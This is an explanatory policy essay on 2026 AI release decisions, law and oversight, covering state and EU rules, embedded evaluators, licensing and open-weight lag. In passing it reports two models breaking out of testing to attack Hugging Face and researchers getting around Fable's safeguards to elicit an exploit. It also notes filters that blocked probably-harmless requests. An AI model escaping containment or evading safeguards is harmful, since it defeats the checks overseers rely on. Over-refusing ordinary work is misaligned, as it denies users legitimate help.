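| Before release | Misuse by the public | Everything that happens earlier | The restrictions on Mythos Preview and on Astra's cyber skills |

The check at release is still the most useful one against ordinary misuse, because release raises the number of people with access from thousands to perhaps hundreds of millions. Nothing that happened in 2026 justifies dropping it. But delaying release does not reduce the risk of theft, since the parameters are already on the company's servers.

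Suppose thieves have a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing a model's parameters, and the company keeps the model for two years. The total chance of theft is about 10 per cent, whether or not the company sells the model. If the company delays training for six weeks to work on security and cuts the yearly chance to 2 per cent, the total falls to about 4 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from the better security and very little from the six weeks without a model to steal, so the delay is worth little unless the company uses the time well.

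Internal use is harder to handle with a single gate. Anthropic would have missed the evidence that came from using Mythos Preview if it had kept all staff away until it understood how the model behaved, but giving everyone access at once without monitoring could have seriously damaged its own systems. A company can start with a few people and limited tools, and allow more only after each period of monitored use has gone well. Anthropic came closer to this when it delayed full internal use in the autumn than it had with its 24-hour review in February.

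The test environment needs the strictest rule, because the clearest harm occurred there. Before running the new model in it, the developer can have specialists and weaker models try to break out. The rule can then be that nobody runs the new model there if anything gets out.

This also suggests a way around part of the difficulty with gates before training. A developer can't forecast particular skills well, but it can check its own readiness before the model exists. It can hire a team to try to steal its current model's parameters, measure how much of its research its monitoring covers, and delay the next training run until its security and monitoring both meet a published standard. Anthropic's November delay took this form, but without a published standard.

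Readiness can't completely replace forecasting. Protecting a model from a state takes different security than protecting it from ordinary criminals, and a company has to decide which to prepare for before it knows what its next model can do.

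## Who decides, and what if competitors do not stop?

In nearly all cases so far, the company that built a model also decided whether to release it. The main exception came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Legislators have mostly left the decision with developers and required them to explain it.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its heavier duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain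 how far outside evaluators took part, but no official has to approve any of this.

The law also requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The attack on Hugging Face might not have counted as one, because the category for loss of control covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury.

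New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

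Anthropic supported both laws. Amodei wrote in a June 2026 essay that rules written too early might impose pointless duties and miss the main dangers, whereas disclosure would produce the evidence for more precise rules later. Williams and Freund point out that these laws and the European Union's built on the companies' own frameworks. A weakness of this approach is that a company with a vaguer framework has less to violate.

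The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case before release. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations in training a model, or of learning that it will reach them. It must then assess and reduce any large-scale ("systemic") risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it set measurable risk tiers for several dangers, including cyberattack, with at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They state beforehand which tiers they would accept, and promise to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable.

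Signatories also give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, or up to 15 working days later if they file an interim report. The office doesn't have to approve the report before the model is released. But the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer may not have to report on a prototype it never intends to sell, which would exempt the more capable of the two models that attacked Hugging Face.

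The US government has no comparable law. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework. According to the October Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the framework gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials finished the framework by its August deadline and that the tests measure how well a model can hack. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what test score would worry the government.

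| Arrangement | Who decides on release | What the developer owes by then | What can happen if it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's leaders | Whatever its own policy requires | The company decides |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | A published framework and risk summary | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Much the same as in California | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
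| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, but the Commission can step in | Early notice of a large model, and a report to the AI Office | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| US voluntary framework | The developer | Hacking tests, if it takes part | Nothing published |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AISI, had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills.

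The next day, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing. He wrote that if a model presents unacceptable risks, "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment", as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own lead.

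Two days later, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's own models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

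The letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* (2026) that officials had phoned Amodei about the problem and later complained that he didn't take it seriously enough.

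Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. These models stayed on sale throughout. Anthropic regarded the work as routine defence, which Fable's filters blocked only because the company had set them to stop many requests that were probably harmless.

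Mowshowitz thought the government was asking for something impossible. He argued that a model has to recognise flaws in code to be good at repairing it, so Anthropic could either stop blocking such requests or take away much of Fable's ability to program. Anthropic partly avoided this choice by training a new filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Mowshowitz was right that the fix would have a drawback, because the filter also blocked ordinary programming work more often, but Fable could still write code.

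On 26 June officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to play down the finding. The government may have been right to act before it knew how serious the problem was, since someone with a real universal jailbreak could do a lot of damage in a weekend. But nobody had published a standard for how bad a jailbreak must be before officials withdraw a model, or what a company must do to get it back. By contrast, when American aviation officials order repairs to a type of aircraft, their directive normally describes the unsafe condition and how the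 owner must correct it.

Without such a standard, Anthropic could not have designed its safeguards to meet one, and other developers learned little about how officials would treat them. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies would have to stop releasing frontier models. This seems right, because nobody knows how to build a model that resists every jailbreak.

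Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low for added capability, since weaker models could do the same, but it might score high for ease of use. A regulator would have to decide how to combine the four scores, and Anthropic's first description gave no weights. If added capability doesn't count for most of the total, officials might again recall a model for something competing models can also do.

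### Assessors inside the companies

A company that judges its own models can at least let outsiders observe the process. In September, Amodei proposed that frontier developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed.

In its October post *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access as embedded evaluators, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Johnson also lists SecureBio and Accenture among Anthropic's embedded evaluators. OpenAI's November post, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope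 and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The right to publish has already been useful. METR openly criticised Anthropic's August risk report, although redactions hid much of its evidence from readers.

Anthropic's safety policy also provides for formal reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic may choose only reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve them. The reviewers see almost everything. They must keep trade secrets confidential but may otherwise publish any criticism, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. However, Anthropic gives them the report up to a week after it goes to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so the company may have made its decision before anyone reads the review.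 The policy lists finishing reviews earlier as a future goal.

Unlike METR, bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to stop. Britain's offshore regulator has that kind of power over oil platforms. An embedded assessor without that power can still warn the public and embarrass the company, which puts some pressure on a company that wants to look responsible and much less on one that doesn't.

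### Should developers need a licence?

A licensing regulator would give an official that power over AI. Medicines are a useful model because the regulator can stop a drug at more than one stage. In the United States, a company must submit its plans before the first trial of a new drug in people, and wait 30 days in case the regulator objects. It then needs approval, based on the trial results, before it can sell the drug. An AI regulator could approve the test environment before anyone removes a model's safeguards, and later decide whether the model can be released. The Hugging Face attack began at the testing stage.

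Licensing would move the decision to people who don't profit from the release. It would also apply to every developer in the country, so a careful company would lose less by waiting. Anthropic's policy accepts much of this reasoning and says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

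Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why the rules would be hard to write. If developers needed a licence above a certain threshold of training computation, officials would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computation that another model used to write training examples. Companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also almost certainly have missed OpenAI's small o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming.

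Officials could base the rules directly on dangerous abilities instead. But Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone yet understands these abilities well enough to write them into law, and they point out that the abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. They would regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. The rules could then cover how a company protects its secrets and watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems, as well as what its models can do.

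Licensing the company, as governments license banks, fits the events of 2026 better than licensing each released model, because it would cover prototypes and test environments. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, so their proposal need not be lenient. A government could license the company and still require approval for particular models.

Speed is a harder problem for a regulator. American regulators aim to review a standard application for a new medicine in about ten months. If METR's latest trend continued, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete would grow about sevenfold in that time. A review of an AI model could be much faster, but the regulator would need staff who could run the tests and understand the results. Without them, it might rely on the companies. American aviation officials had delegated much of the certification work on the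 Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Opponents of licensing can also cite June as a warning about officials with the power to block a model. But the government had no licensing law then and used export controls instead. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in the use of such controls. Officials will still have them if Congress passes no licensing law. A statute could require officials to publish criteria, give reasons and decide by a deadline. Anthropic asked for much the same on the night of the withdrawal, when it said it still believed the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

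### Promises that depend on competitors

In most countries no regulator can yet make every developer wait, so each company has to consider what the others will do. Anthropic's policy describes this as a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace. The developer that paused also loses its chance to study the most advanced models and to influence the industry.

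The argument that Anthropic should continue because its competitors won't stop needs more support than it usually gets. Suppose Anthropic's work adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe over some period, and its competitors' work adds 3. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, the total added risk falls from 4 points to 3. Continuing is safer only if Anthropic's presence lowers the risk from its competitors by more than 1 point, for example because they copy its safeguards.

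Amodei offers some evidence that a company's safety practices can influence its competitors. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he concedes that a leading company also accelerates the field, which would raise the risk from its competitors. Nobody has measured either effect, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's choice lowers the total risk.

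Three of the policy's commitments depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
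- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The two commitments to delay may already matter, since Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold. One covers a race with a clear leader. The other covers a race in which everyone is demonstrably careful, and it requires evidence about "all competitors", which a single secretive competitor is enough to rule out. In the present race, several leading companies are close together and there is little public proof of how safe they are. Neither commitment would make Anthropic wait in that situation, which is the one that worries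 it most.

Anthropic says it might pause even if its competitors don't, and the delays it announced in November show that it sometimes will. If it justifies going ahead mainly by the risks its competitors already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This is a real check, though both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance. Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

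### How much time one developer can buy

Open-weight models limit how long any company can keep a skill away from attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used different models and tests and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

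Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in SaferAI's tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

If Epoch AI's lag holds for OpenAI's Astra, released on 3 September 2026, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would appear between early March and early April 2027. At the short end of AISI's range, it could appear in early January. Either date could be wrong by months. Models that jump ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did, may take longer to match. Withholding a model might also lengthen the lag if open-weight developers learn by training on its answers.

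The benefit to defenders depends on the kind of restraint. A developer that builds a model and gives it only to vetted defenders lets them start fixing flaws before attackers have a similar tool. If the developer never builds the model, defenders get a head start only if another company builds one and restricts access to it. The strict limit in the earlier worked example, which ruled out the skill altogether, would therefore give defenders less time to prepare for cyberattacks than restricted access would, unless other developers adopted it too. It would still prevent theft of that model and accidents during its testing.

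In the earlier example, a quarter of vulnerable machines are too old to repair, and the owners of the rest fix half of their remaining unrepaired machines each month. Suppose defenders also need two months to find the flaws and write repairs before owners can install them.

| When attackers get a comparable model without safeguards | Time left to install repairs | Machines still open to attack |
|---|---|---|
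| After 3 months, from a careless competitor | 1 month | 63% |
| After 4 months, AISI's shortest lag | 2 months | 44% |
| After 6 months, Epoch AI's shorter lag | 4 months | 30% |
| After 7 months, Epoch AI's longer lag | 5 months | 27% |

In this example, if a competitor releases a similar model without safeguards after three months instead of six, the share of exposed machines more than doubles. Faster repairs can offset some of this increase. With a four-month lag, if defenders needed one month instead of two to write repairs, 34 per cent of machines would be exposed instead of 44 per cent.

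Security fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users received them. Software makers could use a head start to get fixes to users sooner after publication. Owners could replace machines that can't be repaired or disconnect them from the internet, which would lower the 25 per cent that patching can't reach.

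Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models have made it pointless to debate restricting closed ones. He cites a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that organisations should prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. He is right that restricting a closed model can't permanently keep hacking skill from attackers. But a delay of four to seven months is long enough to repair many machines, so it still matters whether developers restrict access and what defenders do in the meantime.

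### Amodei's proposals and the replies

One company's restraint gains little time if its competitors don't follow, and in November Amodei asked Congress to require them to. His outline for a law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

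Johnson describes two ways Amodei would slow frontier AI development. The government could limit how much computing power companies use for AI research, or it could block the training and release of new models until they have matching safeguards. Amodei is open to both but prefers required pauses, because a company can end a pause by making its technology safer. He suggested that Congress could let the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal body, decide when a pause is needed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, so states can go further in most areas.

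A required pause of this kind would work like the capability thresholds in companies' policies, except that an official would decide whether the safeguards were good enough. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards and for limits, which would change over time, on how far AI's intelligence should surpass people's. Those limits sound more like a ceiling, which would be firmer because a company couldn't get past it by adding filters. But "intelligence" is even harder to measure than hacking skill, and a limit that changes over time protects people only if somebody other than the companies decides when to raise it.

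Huamani reported that when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, some other technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Congress may be more receptive after the November elections, since House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has said AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority.

An American law would not bind Z.ai. If every American developer paused for six weeks and open-weight developers continued at the same pace, a lag of six and a half months would shrink to about five. A six-month pause would nearly eliminate it. The lag might shrink less if open-weight developers depend on American models for ideas or training data.

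A pause of a few weeks to improve security and monitoring is much easier to defend than a long pause by a single country. The Noahpinion article *Should we pace AI self improvement* suggests that a slowdown could also allow time for better security around biological laboratories and for alignment research, both of which may take longer than six weeks. A longer pause would need China's cooperation. Amodei wants the United States to seek that cooperation while keeping its export controls on China, and he welcomed an agreement between the two governments to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
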